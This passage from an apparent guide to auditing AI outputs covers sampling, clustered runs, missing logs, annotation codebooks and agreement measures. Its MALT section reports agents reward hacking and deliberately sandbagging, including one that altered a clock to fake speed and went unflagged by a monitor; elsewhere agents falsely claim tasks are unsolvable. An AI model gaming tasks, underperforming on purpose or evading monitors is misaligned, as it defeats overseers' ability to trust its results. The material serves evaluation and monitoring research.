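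### Dividing the labels among the groups

The most precise overall estimate from a fixed number of labels comes from dividing them among strata in proportion to N × S, the stratum's size multiplied by the standard deviation within it. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published this rule in 1934, and *TS-Neyman* (2026) states it in this, its usual form. A larger stratum gets more labels because it counts for more in the total. A stratum with mixed results gets more because a few labels reveal less about it than they would if its outputs were all the same, in which case one label would be enough.

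In the example, N × S is 500 × 0.30 = 150 for mental health and 9,500 × 0.14 = 1,330 for the rest. Mental health should therefore get 150/1,480 of the 400 labels, or about 41.

| Division of 400 labels | Mental health | Other | Overall margin | Mental health margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 200 | 200 | 1.8 points | 3.2 points |
| In proportion to size | 20 | 380 | 1.5 points | 13 points |
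| Neyman | 41 | 359 | 1.4 points | 8.8 points |

The gain over a proportional division is tiny here, and this seems to be common. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with strata based on the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 points for an equal division, 2.46 for a proportional one and 2.41 for Neyman's, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. The equal division was less accurate than a simple random sample because some confidence levels contained very few answers. Stated confidence was badly calibrated in many of the models tested, but this doesn't bias the estimate, since the method uses it only to form groups.

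Neyman's rule also requires the standard deviations, which evaluators have to guess before labelling, using a small pilot sample or a model's predictions. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) estimated the accuracy of image classifiers and found that poor guesses sometimes made Neyman's rule worse than simple random sampling. With better predictions, the rule did at least as well.

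Neyman's rule is more valuable when a few outputs have a large influence on the result. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) simulated audits of online conversations that people had already labelled in full, including estimates in which a few comments weighed heavily. Under uniform sampling, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time for 47 combinations of dataset and estimated quantity. Under a stratified design that used Neyman's rule, this happened for only 12. For an ordinary failure rate, it is probably good enough to divide labels in proportion to group size, with a minimum number for each important group, and this doesn't require guessing how much outputs vary within each group.

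### Repeated runs and repeated users

Counting each output as a separate piece of evidence, as we have so far, is wrong when outputs come in clusters, such as ten runs of the same task or many conversations with the same user. If an agent fails a task on the first run because a tool is missing, it will probably fail the other nine too, and labelling those runs adds little information.

The design effect measures the loss. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters*, from research on general practice, defines it as the variance of an estimate from a clustered sample divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. For clusters of *m* outputs it is

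1 + (m − 1)r

where *r* is the correlation between two outputs from the same cluster. If *r* is 0, the design effect is 1 and nothing is lost. If *r* is 1, all the outputs in a cluster are identical, the design effect is *m*, and the evaluator really has only one observation per cluster.

One of Dubois and colleagues' cybersecurity evaluations had 40 tasks, each run ten times, for a total of 400 outputs. If the correlation between runs of the same task were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 400 outputs would give only as much information as about 73 independent ones. The margin of error on a 5% failure rate would then be 5.0 percentage points instead of 2.1.

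A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for agents. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. The correlation was between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and between 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents. At ten runs per task, the GAIA range would make 400 outputs worth between 50 and 107 independent ones. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most correlations in studies of student groups are below 0.20. Repeated runs of one task are much more alike than students in one class, so ignoring the clusters is a bigger mistake with agent outputs.

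Mustahsan and colleagues regard a high correlation as good because it means that the agent behaves consistently, but it also makes estimates of the failure rate less precise. Their formula for a confidence interval divides by the total number of runs as if the runs were independent, which is inconsistent with the variance formula later in the paper. In the 40-task example, treating the runs as independent would make the interval less than half as wide as it should be.

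They are right, though, that for a fixed number of runs it is better to use more tasks and run each fewer times. The table shows this for 400 runs and a correlation of 0.5.

| Tasks × runs | Design effect | Worth this many independent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 400 × 1 | 1 | 400 |
| 100 × 4 | 2.5 | 160 |
| 40 × 10 | 5.5 | 73 |
| 10 × 40 | 20.5 | 20 |

Evaluators often have no more tasks to add, and the right margin of error then depends on what they want to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the claim is only about the 40 tasks in the example, the only uncertainty comes from variation between runs, and the margin is about 1.5 points. If the claim is about similar tasks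 in general, the choice of tasks adds uncertainty too, and the margin is 5.0 points. The ordinary formula's margin of 2.1 points is wrong for both claims. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population.

When clusters vary in size, evaluators can calculate a clustered standard error from the data. For every pair of outputs in the same cluster, Miller's formula multiplies their deviations from the average. It then divides the sum of these products by n² and adds the result to the ordinary squared standard error. Pairs that fail together increase the total. On DROP, a benchmark with several questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, a design effect of about 9.3, so each question provided about a ninth as much information as an independent one. The Python library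 *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered standard errors from a table of results. These are unreliable when there are few clusters, and in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave correct intervals for small evaluations.

With user conversations, the problem depends on how the evaluator draws the sample. If the evaluator draws 400 conversations at random from millions of users, hardly any two will share a user, and the design effect is close to 1. If the evaluator picks 100 users and reads four conversations from each, a correlation of 0.2 between conversations from the same user would make the 400 only as informative as 250 independent ones. Reading one random conversation per user removes the correlation but gives a user with 100 conversations the same weight as a user with one. To estimate the share of conversations that fail, the evaluator then has to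 weight each sampled conversation by the number its user had.

Correlation can also help when comparing two models on the same tasks. Both will tend to fail the hard ones, so the difference between their scores varies less than it would if their results were unrelated. Miller recommends analysing the difference on each task. Suppose one model fails 5% of 400 tasks and another 8%, with one run per task. If the results are treated as separate samples, the difference is 3 ± 3.4 points, which could easily be chance. Analysing the difference on each task gives 3 ± 2.4 points if the results have a correlation of 0.5, which probably isn't chance.

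### Outputs missing from the list

Evaluators can sample only from the outputs they have, a list statisticians call the sampling frame. This list is often incomplete because users delete conversations, systems cut long transcripts short, and logging sometimes fails. A random sample represents only the outputs on the list, and none of the intervals above account for the missing ones. Adding labels makes this worse in one respect, because it narrows the interval around a value that may be wrong.

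Missing outputs can bias a sample if they differ from the ones that were kept, and there is often reason to think they do. A user may be more likely to delete a distressing conversation than a request for a recipe. A crash that ends an agent's run may also stop the log. If a system keeps only the first part of each transcript, reviewers will undercount failures that tend to happen late.

Assuming first that none of the missing outputs failed, and then that all of them did, shows how much they could change the overall failure rate. Choi and colleagues calculate such bounds for outputs that nobody has audited, and the same arithmetic works for outputs that nobody can audit. If 8% of conversations are missing and 2.4% of the rest fail, the overall rate is between 2.2% (0.92 × 2.4%) and 10.2% (2.2% + 8%). Both extremes are unlikely, but even a 20% failure rate among the missing conversations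 would raise the overall rate to 3.8%.

Unlogged outputs have a much greater effect on claims about rare behaviour. If reviewers find no case in 3,000 random outputs, the rule of three puts the rate below 0.1% of logged outputs. But if 2% of outputs were never logged, the rate across all outputs could be as high as 2.1%, and further labelling cannot bring that limit below 2%. Similarly, *Missing data as data* points out that hearing of no burglaries from 99% of a city's residents is much better evidence than hearing of none from 10%.

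Evaluators sometimes create the gap themselves. Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs before their analysis, while Mustahsan and colleagues kept runs that timed out and marked them as wrong answers. If 100 of 1,000 runs time out and 45 of the other 900 fail, dropping the timeouts gives a failure rate of 5.0%, and counting them as failures gives 14.5%. It makes sense to drop timeouts caused by the evaluator's slow server and to count those caused by the agent getting stuck in a loop. Reading some of the timed-out runs should show which cause is more common, and reporting both figures shows readers how much the choice changes the result.

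An outside auditor has a harder problem, because the developer usually supplies the list. The auditor can ask for independent totals, such as the number of requests the company billed for, and compare them with the number of logged conversations. The auditor could also hold test conversations and check whether they appear in the log. These checks can reveal that outputs are missing, but not what they contained.

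## Running an annotation project: instructions, reviewers and quality checks

Random sampling determines which outputs people label, but wrong labels can still make the resulting estimate inaccurate. A confidence interval accounts for sampling error but assumes that every label is right. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) cites estimates that 6.1% of the test examples in CoNLL-2003, a popular dataset for recognising names in text, have wrong labels. For GoEmotions, which sorts comments by emotion, the estimate is as high as 30%.

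Suppose a team has drawn 400 conversations at random to estimate how often a health chatbot gives harmful answers. Before anyone labels them, the team has to decide what "harmful" means.

### Turning a vague rule into a usable one

A first draft of the codebook might say "label the answer harmful if it could harm the user". Two sensible reviewers could apply this very differently. One might count an upsetting answer as harm, or an answer so unhelpful that the user gives up looking for treatment, while the other counts only physical injury. A more usable version would be:

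*Label "harmful: yes" if the answer advises or reassures the user in a way that, if they acted on it, would put someone at serious risk of injury or delay urgent care. Judge the answer by what the user had told the chatbot at that point. Ignore tone and general unhelpfulness.*

Examples then show where the limits are.

| Case | Conversation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Included | A user has chest pain spreading to the left arm. The chatbot says it is probably a strained muscle and suggests waiting until Monday. | Yes. Following the advice would delay urgent care. |
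| Excluded | A user asks for the usual dose of paracetamol. The chatbot declines and suggests asking a pharmacist. | No. The answer is unhelpful, but following it is safe. |
| Borderline | A user asks for the usual adult dose of ibuprofen. The chatbot gives the correct dose but doesn't ask about pregnancy, in which the drug can be unsafe. | No, because the user had not mentioned a pregnancy. If she had said she was seven months pregnant, yes. |

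The borderline case is the most useful of the three because it settles whether failing to ask a question counts as harm. Reviewers can use the written reason to judge a chatbot that doesn't ask about allergies in the same way.

### Piloting, revising and training

Klie and colleagues recommend working in cycles. Reviewers label a small batch, then the team checks the labels and revises the codebook or retrains the reviewers before the next batch. The first cycles are the pilot, and the batches can grow once the labels are good enough. The rules change only between batches, so everyone working on a batch uses the same ones.

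In the chatbot project, three reviewers could each label the same 40 conversations, drawn separately from the 400. If two of them label a recommendation of herbal tea for insomnia as harmful and the third does not, the codebook needs a rule about treatments that are useless but safe.

Dubois and colleagues had to make a change of this kind to their codebook for refusals by cybersecurity agents. Its four categories were no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal. An indirect refusal meant the agent avoided the task without openly refusing. The team then noticed agents that gave up and claimed the challenge was unsolvable, much like the "soft refusals" in the UK AI Security Institute's transcripts. One reviewer could have labelled such a run "no refusal", because the agent had tried, and another "indirect refusal". The team extended the definition of an indirect refusal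 to include these runs.

A change like this makes some earlier labels out of date. The team should therefore save every version of the codebook with its date, what changed and why, and store the version number with each label. It can then find and relabel only the runs that the change might affect, in this case those in which the agent stopped early. If a scanner uses the same codebook, Dubois and colleagues advise writing any change of meaning into the codebook, because changing only the scanner's prompt would leave people and the scanner following different rules.

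Reviewers also need practice before their labels count. For *ADRA-Bank* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that do academic research, domain experts first summarised a shared set of papers using a standard rubric and reviewed each other's summaries. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, required experts to pass a video interview, background check, training course and quiz.

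Many projects leave out these steps or don't report them. Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or checking. Few mentioned a pilot or training for annotators, and the researchers rated the quality management in 30% as subpar. They also point out that hardly anyone has measured how much each step improves the labels. The case for a pilot therefore rests mainly on experience, although a team probably can't find the gaps in a codebook without trying it out.

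### Random order and hidden information

Reviewers get tired and their standards shift. If someone labels all of one model's outputs in the morning and all of another's in the afternoon, and gets stricter over the day, the second model will look worse than it is. Labeling the outputs in random order spreads this effect over both models, though it doesn't prevent the shift.

Dubois and colleagues would also hide the scanner's verdict and the result the researcher expects. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara's experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) supports this. They had 410 crowd workers label excerpts from community discussions in New York and Boston with themes such as vaccine hesitancy or street violence. Some workers saw only the excerpt, while others also saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

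Workers often adopted the suggestions, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. The models scored significantly higher when the researchers measured their accuracy against these labels than against labels from people who had seen no suggestions. The suggestions didn't save time. Workers took 54 seconds per New York excerpt without them and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, though a short extra question about the suggestions may explain part of the difference. Workers felt more confident in their answers with the suggestions.

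These themes were subjective, and a person checking whether an agent deleted a file would probably be harder to sway. Still, the error favours the model under test, so reviewers labelling a validation set should not see the scanner's answer. Teams that have a model draft the labels, as in *Failure as a Process*, could measure the effect by having reviewers label a random sample without drafts.

It is harder to hide which model produced an output. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files their experts compared but didn't change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, so some experts may have guessed which model produced a file.

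### Second labels, known answers and adjudication

In the chatbot project, a second reviewer could independently label a random 100 of the 400 conversations. How often the two reviewers' labels match is a guide to how much the labels on the other 300 depend on who read them. The 100 have to be random because reviewers would agree more often on a set of easy conversations.

The team can also mix in items whose answers it already knows. Schroeder and colleagues first gave a small set of New York excerpts to 15 people and picked four labels on which 13 or 14 of them agreed. They then mixed two check questions into each worker's 20 excerpts, and workers failed 11.6% of the checks. With a yes-or-no label, someone who guessed would pass two checks a quarter of the time, but would pass ten checks only about one time in a thousand.

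Items chosen for high agreement are easy, so they mostly test attention. To test whether reviewers understand the codebook, a team needs harder items, such as new conversations whose correct label depends on the rule about missing questions. The set should also include many positive cases. If only 3% of answers are harmful, a reviewer who labels every answer "no" is right 97% of the time on an unselected sample.

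When two reviewers disagree, someone has to settle the label. For *ADRA-Bank*, two experts labelled every item independently, then a senior annotator compared their labels and resolved the differences in a structured discussion. Most of the datasets that Klie and colleagues surveyed used a majority vote. This is quicker, but it can't settle a split between two reviewers and doesn't reveal why they disagreed. A discussion can show whether one of them misread the transcript or the codebook has a gap. The team should keep the original labels, because agreement between reviewers can't be measured from the adjudicated ones. The 96.05% agreement reported for *ADRA-Bank* was measured before adjudication.

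If each conversation takes ten minutes to read, the whole project might cost this much:

| Step | Readings | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 3 reviewers on the same 40 conversations | 120 | 20 |
| One label for each of the 400 | 400 | 67 |
| Second label for 100 | 100 | 17 |
| 20 known-answer items for each of 3 reviewers | 60 | 10 |
| Adjudicating 20 disagreements at 15 minutes each | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 700 | 118 |

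The checks add about 77% to the cost of labelling everything once. If the team has to cut costs, it should probably reduce the second labels before it reduces the pilot, because a bad rule affects all 400 labels.

### Yes or no, scale, count or comparison

Dubois and colleagues distinguish yes-or-no labels, graded categories or scales, counts, and pairwise preferences, in which the reviewer picks the better of two outputs.

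| Form | Example | Time | Main threat to consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Harmful: yes | Usually least, since the reviewer can often stop at the first clear case | Cases close to the single boundary |
| Graded scale | Harm: 0 to 3 | More, since the reviewer must also judge severity | A boundary between every two grades |
| Count | Three harmful statements | Most per transcript, since the reviewer must read to the end | What counts as one instance |
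| Pairwise preference | Answer A is better than B | Two outputs to read for each judgement | Which output comes first, and what "better" means |

The yes-or-no form is a sensible default for estimating how common a failure is. But it doesn't distinguish a risky dose from a fatal one, so a team that cares about severity needs a scale with a definition for every grade. Counting can also be ambiguous. In the institute's study, for example, a reviewer could count model B4's repeated refusals as one refusal per run or as hundreds.

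Pairwise comparison suits work that has no simple right answer, such as a slide deck or a legal memo. In *GDPval*, experts compared models' work with human professionals' work on 220 tasks. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. With three samples per task and three graders per sample, evaluating one model required 1,980 comparisons, which would take nearly 2,000 hours if experts made each one separately. An output can also win a comparison and still be unacceptable or even harmful, so an auditor can't derive a failure rate from preferences.

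No one has established which form is best for which purpose. Dubois and colleagues list two open questions, at least for scanners: whether labels should be yes-or-no or graded, and whether ratings should be pairwise or absolute. The pilot is an easy opportunity to try two forms on the same batch, time reviewers on each and compare how often they agree.

### Choosing the reviewers

The researcher who designed the evaluation knows the task, the tools and the codebook, and can start immediately. But researchers usually expect a certain result, so they need blinding and a random order more than other reviewers do. Dubois and colleagues labelled refusals themselves on the grounds that these labels are relatively objective.

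Domain experts can spot errors that others would miss, such as a wrong dose or a misquoted law, but they are expensive and hard to find. Crowd workers are easier to recruit in large numbers, and Klie and colleagues cite several studies in which their labels were about as good as experts'. However, crowd workers need more checking and a task they can learn from written instructions. For example, they can reliably say whether a chatbot told someone to call an ambulance, but they probably can't judge whether the person needed one.

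The team must also decide how many people to use. There is a good case for making a single expert responsible for all the labels, because one person applies one standard, can revise the codebook without a meeting, and can answer for the result. Some projects can find or afford only one expert, and *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) treats that person's labels as the correct ones. Where several experts are available, it regards their combined labels as the more reliable reference.

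When a single expert does all the labeling, nobody can see how much the labels depend on that person. The expert can relabel some items a month later to check whether their own standard has changed, but only a second annotator can show whether someone else would read the codebook the same way. *LongRCA Bench* would have missed the disagreements between its annotators if it had used only one per run.

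One careful reviewer is enough for a feature that anyone can verify, such as whether a tool call failed. Judgments of harm, tone or quality need independent reviewers for at least part of the set. A reasonable compromise is to have several people label the outputs and make one expert responsible for the codebook and for resolving disagreements.

### The physicians of HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench shows how much experts can disagree even when the rules are specific. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion describes one thing an answer should or shouldn't do and carries positive or negative points. The grader decides only whether the answer meets it. For someone with chest pain, one criterion might give points for telling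 them to call an ambulance, and another might deduct points for recommending a painkiller and rest.

This turns a judgement of overall quality into a series of yes-or-no labels. Scoring one model on every conversation requires at least 48,562 labels, so OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader. To check its grading, physicians graded part of the material by hand, using 34 criteria that several physicians had agreed on.

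*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed these grades, which comprise 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case is one criterion applied to one answer, and nearly all had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. OpenAI reported 55% to 75% agreement, both between physicians and between the model and physicians. Its figures are probably lower because its measure gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, while physicians labelled 77% of cases "met".

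Some of the disagreement came from missing information. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases without any such uncertainty. The rate was about the same, 13.4%, where the medical question had no settled answer. A codebook should therefore specify what to assume when a user has left something out, as the ibuprofen rule does. This won't remove most of the disagreement, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation. No physician graded the same case twice, so it is unclear how much of the rest came from physicians grading inconsistently.

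Differences in how strict physicians were overall explained just 2.4% of the variation in labels, but that is a lot for an audit with a single reviewer. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute a variance of 0.0043 to the physician. Taking the square root, one physician's pass rate would typically lie about 6.6 percentage points from the average. The standard error from sampling 400 cases at a pass rate of 77% is only 2.1 points. If one physician labels all 400, the choice of physician therefore adds more uncertainty than the sampling does, and labeling more cases won't reduce it. Sharing the 400 among four physicians would halve this uncertainty to about 3.3 points without adding any labels.

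### METR's MALT dataset

METR released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) in October 2025. It had begun using language models as monitors to detect reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a task in an unintended way, and sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs below its ability. Both behaviours can spoil an evaluation, but there was no set of correctly labelled transcripts on which to test the monitors.

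MALT has 10,919 agent transcripts from 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them.

| Group | Transcripts | Reviewed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | 1,676 | Yes |
| Benign | 1,014 | Yes |
| Presumed benign | 8,229 | No |

METR found reward hacking by investigating unusual scores, searching for words such as "hack", "exploit" and "cheating", and having models classify some transcripts. Staff reviewed every candidate by hand before including it. The examples of agents giving up with ample resources left came from earlier labelling work. The dataset has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking and 32 of giving up, and METR found none of the most severe kinds of sandbagging.

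To get more positive transcripts, METR instructed models to misbehave, which supplied 1,505 of the 1,676. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the sandbagging runs. That model often mentioned in its reasoning that it had been told to sabotage the task, so METR had another model edit these mentions out. METR checked 100 runs and found no faulty edits, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be up to about 3%.

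METR added labels to the codebook after reviewers found solutions with the answers written into the code and agents that seemed to know they were being tested. It also chose to count failed attempts at misbehaviour, partly because success is often hard to define and partly because models may try to sandbag before they can do it well.

The frequency of a label in MALT doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary runs (its base rate). Of the reviewed transcripts, 62% show some labelled behaviour, mostly because METR prompted for it. Even the 103 natural cases of reward hacking out of 10,919 transcripts don't establish a base rate of 0.9%, because transcripts of cheating without an unusual score or a telltale word were less likely to enter the reviewed set, and some kinds of task produce unusual scores more often than others.

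From the reviewed transcripts, METR estimated that about 6% of the labels on the unreviewed transcripts are wrong. That would mean about 490 transcripts were wrongly presumed benign, nearly three times the 171 natural positives. If METR had tested its monitors on the unreviewed transcripts, even a perfect monitor could have appeared to raise false alarms on 6% of benign runs, so it reported scores only for the reviewed ones.

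On that part, the best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen positive transcript higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Some misses were obvious to a person. For example, one agent altered the clock to make its program seem to run 1,000 times faster, and the monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, rated it 0 out of 10 for suspicion.

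These scores are useful for comparing monitors but may overstate how well the monitors would detect a model that sandbags without being prompted. METR warns that the prompted examples are often blatant, and that subtle sandbagging might look just like the work of a weaker model. The labels are also more trustworthy than the range of examples, because careful reviewers can correct a wrong label but can't supply natural cases that nobody has found.

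### Fatigue, pay and disturbing material

Klie and colleagues list tiredness and distraction among the reasons a reviewer may label the same item differently at different times. Long agent transcripts make this worse because a reviewer may have to read for an hour to find one important line. A team can limit session length and check for fatigue by comparing reviewers' accuracy on known-answer items at the start and end of the day.

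Paying per item rewards people for hurrying, and it underpays them if the team underestimates how long the work takes. Schroeder and colleagues suggested spending 20 to 30 minutes on their task, but workers took 35 on average. A project that set its fee for 25 minutes would have paid 71% of its intended hourly rate. Timing the pilot avoids this, and paying by the hour removes the reason to rush.

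Reviewers of AI outputs may have to read about suicide, abuse or violence, especially when testing whether a model responds safely. Most evidence on how this affects people comes from content moderators, who check posts on online platforms. Moderators often decide within 10 to 30 seconds, sometimes thousands of times per shift, and see many images and videos, so their experience may not fully apply to someone reading forty conversations a day.

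Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of about 200 moderators at one international company. Nearly a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression. Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Those who saw it less often than that scored about the same as the weekly or monthly group. A survey taken at one point in time can't show that daily exposure causes the distress, but if it does, a team could reduce harm with little effort by rotating disturbing items so that nobody reads them every day.

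The evidence for support services is weaker. Moderators who used them had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but no less general distress. Those worried about confidentiality were more distressed, whether or not they used the services. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, a paper on the mental health of people who test AI systems, cites an earlier survey in which talking to colleagues was linked to less distress. The paper also describes contract workers without adequate health cover, including one who had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist. Many annotation projects also hire reviewers on short contracts.

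Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, followed 311 moderators who had paid time during their shifts for a resilience programme. The moderators' secondary traumatic stress did not rise significantly over roughly the first year, while their burnout became slightly worse. Only 131 of the 311 had results at the last stage, and those who coped worst may have been the ones missing. The study had no comparison group, and all the researchers worked for TaskUs, the company that ran the programme.

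Changing the material itself has had mixed results. Savio and colleagues cite studies in which blurring or filtering images reduced negative feelings without slowing the work. In another study, experienced moderators who looked at cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks reported more stress. For text, a team could put a content warning on each item, let reviewers decline a topic without losing pay, and hide images until a reviewer needs them. These measures seem sensible, but their effect on reviewers of AI outputs is largely untested.

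## Measuring agreement and combining conflicting labels

In the health chatbot project, a second reviewer independently labelled 100 of the 400 conversations. The team now needs to measure how well the two sets match and settle on one label where they differ.

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of outputs that both reviewers labeled the same way. Its weakness is that reviewers can agree by chance. Two reviewers who flip a coin for every output will agree on about half of them. If harmful outputs are rare and both reviewers mark almost every output "not harmful" without reading it, they will agree on nearly all of them.

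### Correcting for chance

Most other measures subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 if the reviewers agree exactly as often as expected, and negative if they agree less often. The measures differ mainly in how they calculate the expected agreement.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, is for two reviewers who each put every output into one category. It assumes that each reviewer keeps their own habits but assigns labels at random. If the first reviewer says "yes" to a share *p*₁ of the outputs and the second to a share *p*₂, the expected agreement is

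p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose reviewer A flags 60 of 100 outputs and reviewer B flags only 20, all of which A flagged too. They agree on 60 outputs, the agreement expected by chance is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%, and kappa is 0.29.

Fleiss' kappa pools everyone's labels before calculating the expected agreement. In the same example, the pooled share of "yes" is 40%, so the expected agreement is 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% and kappa falls to 0.17. It falls because pooling treats A's habit of flagging more as disagreement, which is probably what a team wants if its reviewers should be interchangeable. Fleiss' kappa also works for three or more reviewers, as long as every output has the same number of labels. With three or more, the observed agreement is the share of reviewer pairs that agree, so a two-to-one split counts as one third.

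Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha accepts any number of reviewers and tolerates missing labels, since it uses whatever pairs of labels exist for each item. When the labels are yes-or-no and none are missing, it almost equals Fleiss' kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows that the two differ only by a small-sample correction, which shrinks as the number of labels grows.

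Alpha also lets the team choose how much each disagreement counts. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, squaring the difference makes a disagreement between 0 and 3 count nine times as much as one between 2 and 3. Weighted kappa does the same for two reviewers. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored how easy AI models for satellite data were to obtain and run. They often disagreed, but always by one level at the same boundary, and their weighted kappa was 0.912. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio consider weighted measures more appropriate for many annotation tasks but warn that the results are even harder to interpret because they depend on the chosen weights.

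| Situation | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers, unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
| Three or more reviewers, same number of labels on every output | Fleiss' kappa |
| Some labels missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Graded scale | Weighted kappa for two reviewers, or alpha with a distance that grows with the gap |

Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when a codebook has many labels and annotators apply only a few to each item. Menzner and Leidner describe three annotators who marked sentences from news articles with any of 31 kinds of bias. For one sentence, the first annotator chose two labels, and the other two chose only labels that the first had not. Raw agreement was still 89%, because all three left most of the 31 labels unselected. Adding irrelevant labels to the list would have raised it further. Dividing the number of labels two annotators share by the number that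 either chose leaves out the labels neither selected, and gives an average of 22% across the three pairs.

### When the behaviour is rare

Kappa can be surprisingly low when nearly all the outputs belong to one category. Suppose two reviewers judge 1,000 outputs. Both flag the same 10, each flags another 10 alone, and neither flags the other 970. They agree on 980 outputs, or 98%. Each flagged 2%, so the expected agreement is 0.02² + 0.98² = 96.08%, and kappa is

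(0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49

If they had each flagged half of the outputs and still disagreed on 20, expected agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.96.

When one reviewer flags nothing, the observed and expected agreement are equal, so kappa is zero however well the labels match. This happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of harms from AI that people describe on social media. Most of the items its two annotators checked were correct, and one annotator sometimes marked every item correct. The geospatial study reported a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which its raters agreed on all 14 models. If both raters gave all 14 the same score, the formula divides zero by zero, and leaving the value blank would have been clearer.

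Many researchers regard such results as a defect in kappa. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call it a paradox that biases the estimate, and recommend AC1, a measure devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet. For yes-or-no labels, AC1 takes the expected agreement to be 2p(1 − p), where *p* is the pooled share of "yes". This cannot exceed 50%, which Gwet considers the proper limit for chance agreement. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* tested both measures on diagnoses of personality disorders. Four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of schizoid cases. Their kappas were 0.57, 0.60, 0.74 and 1.00, and their AC1 values were 0.76, 0.84, 0.82 and 1.00.

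Others think the low kappa is informative. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three language models labelled the same answers and almost always chose "no" for one category. The researchers took the low kappas as evidence that the models disagreed about which answers to flag. Menzner and Leidner add that AC1 can be positive even when annotators label at random. The last row of the table below shows this for two people who each flag a random 2% of 1,000 outputs. Positive agreement is the share of all "yes" labels that the other reviewer matched.

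| | Both flag | Only one flags | Neither | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare behaviour | 10 | 20 | 970 | 98% | 0.49 | 0.98 | 50% |
| Even split | 490 | 20 | 490 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 98% |
| Rare, flagged at random | 0.4 | 39.2 | 960.4 | 96% | 0 | 0.96 | 2% |

For an audit of rare failures, the second view seems right. In the first row, each reviewer confirmed only half of the other's flags, which matters far more than the 970 outputs that neither flagged. The failure rate is 1% if the auditor counts only shared flags and 3% if one flag is enough. An AC1 of 0.98 would hide this disagreement, and two people who had not read anything would score 0.96. Menzner and Leidner point out that shared "no" labels deserve credit when the absence of a problem is itself the finding, as on an aircraft inspection checklist.

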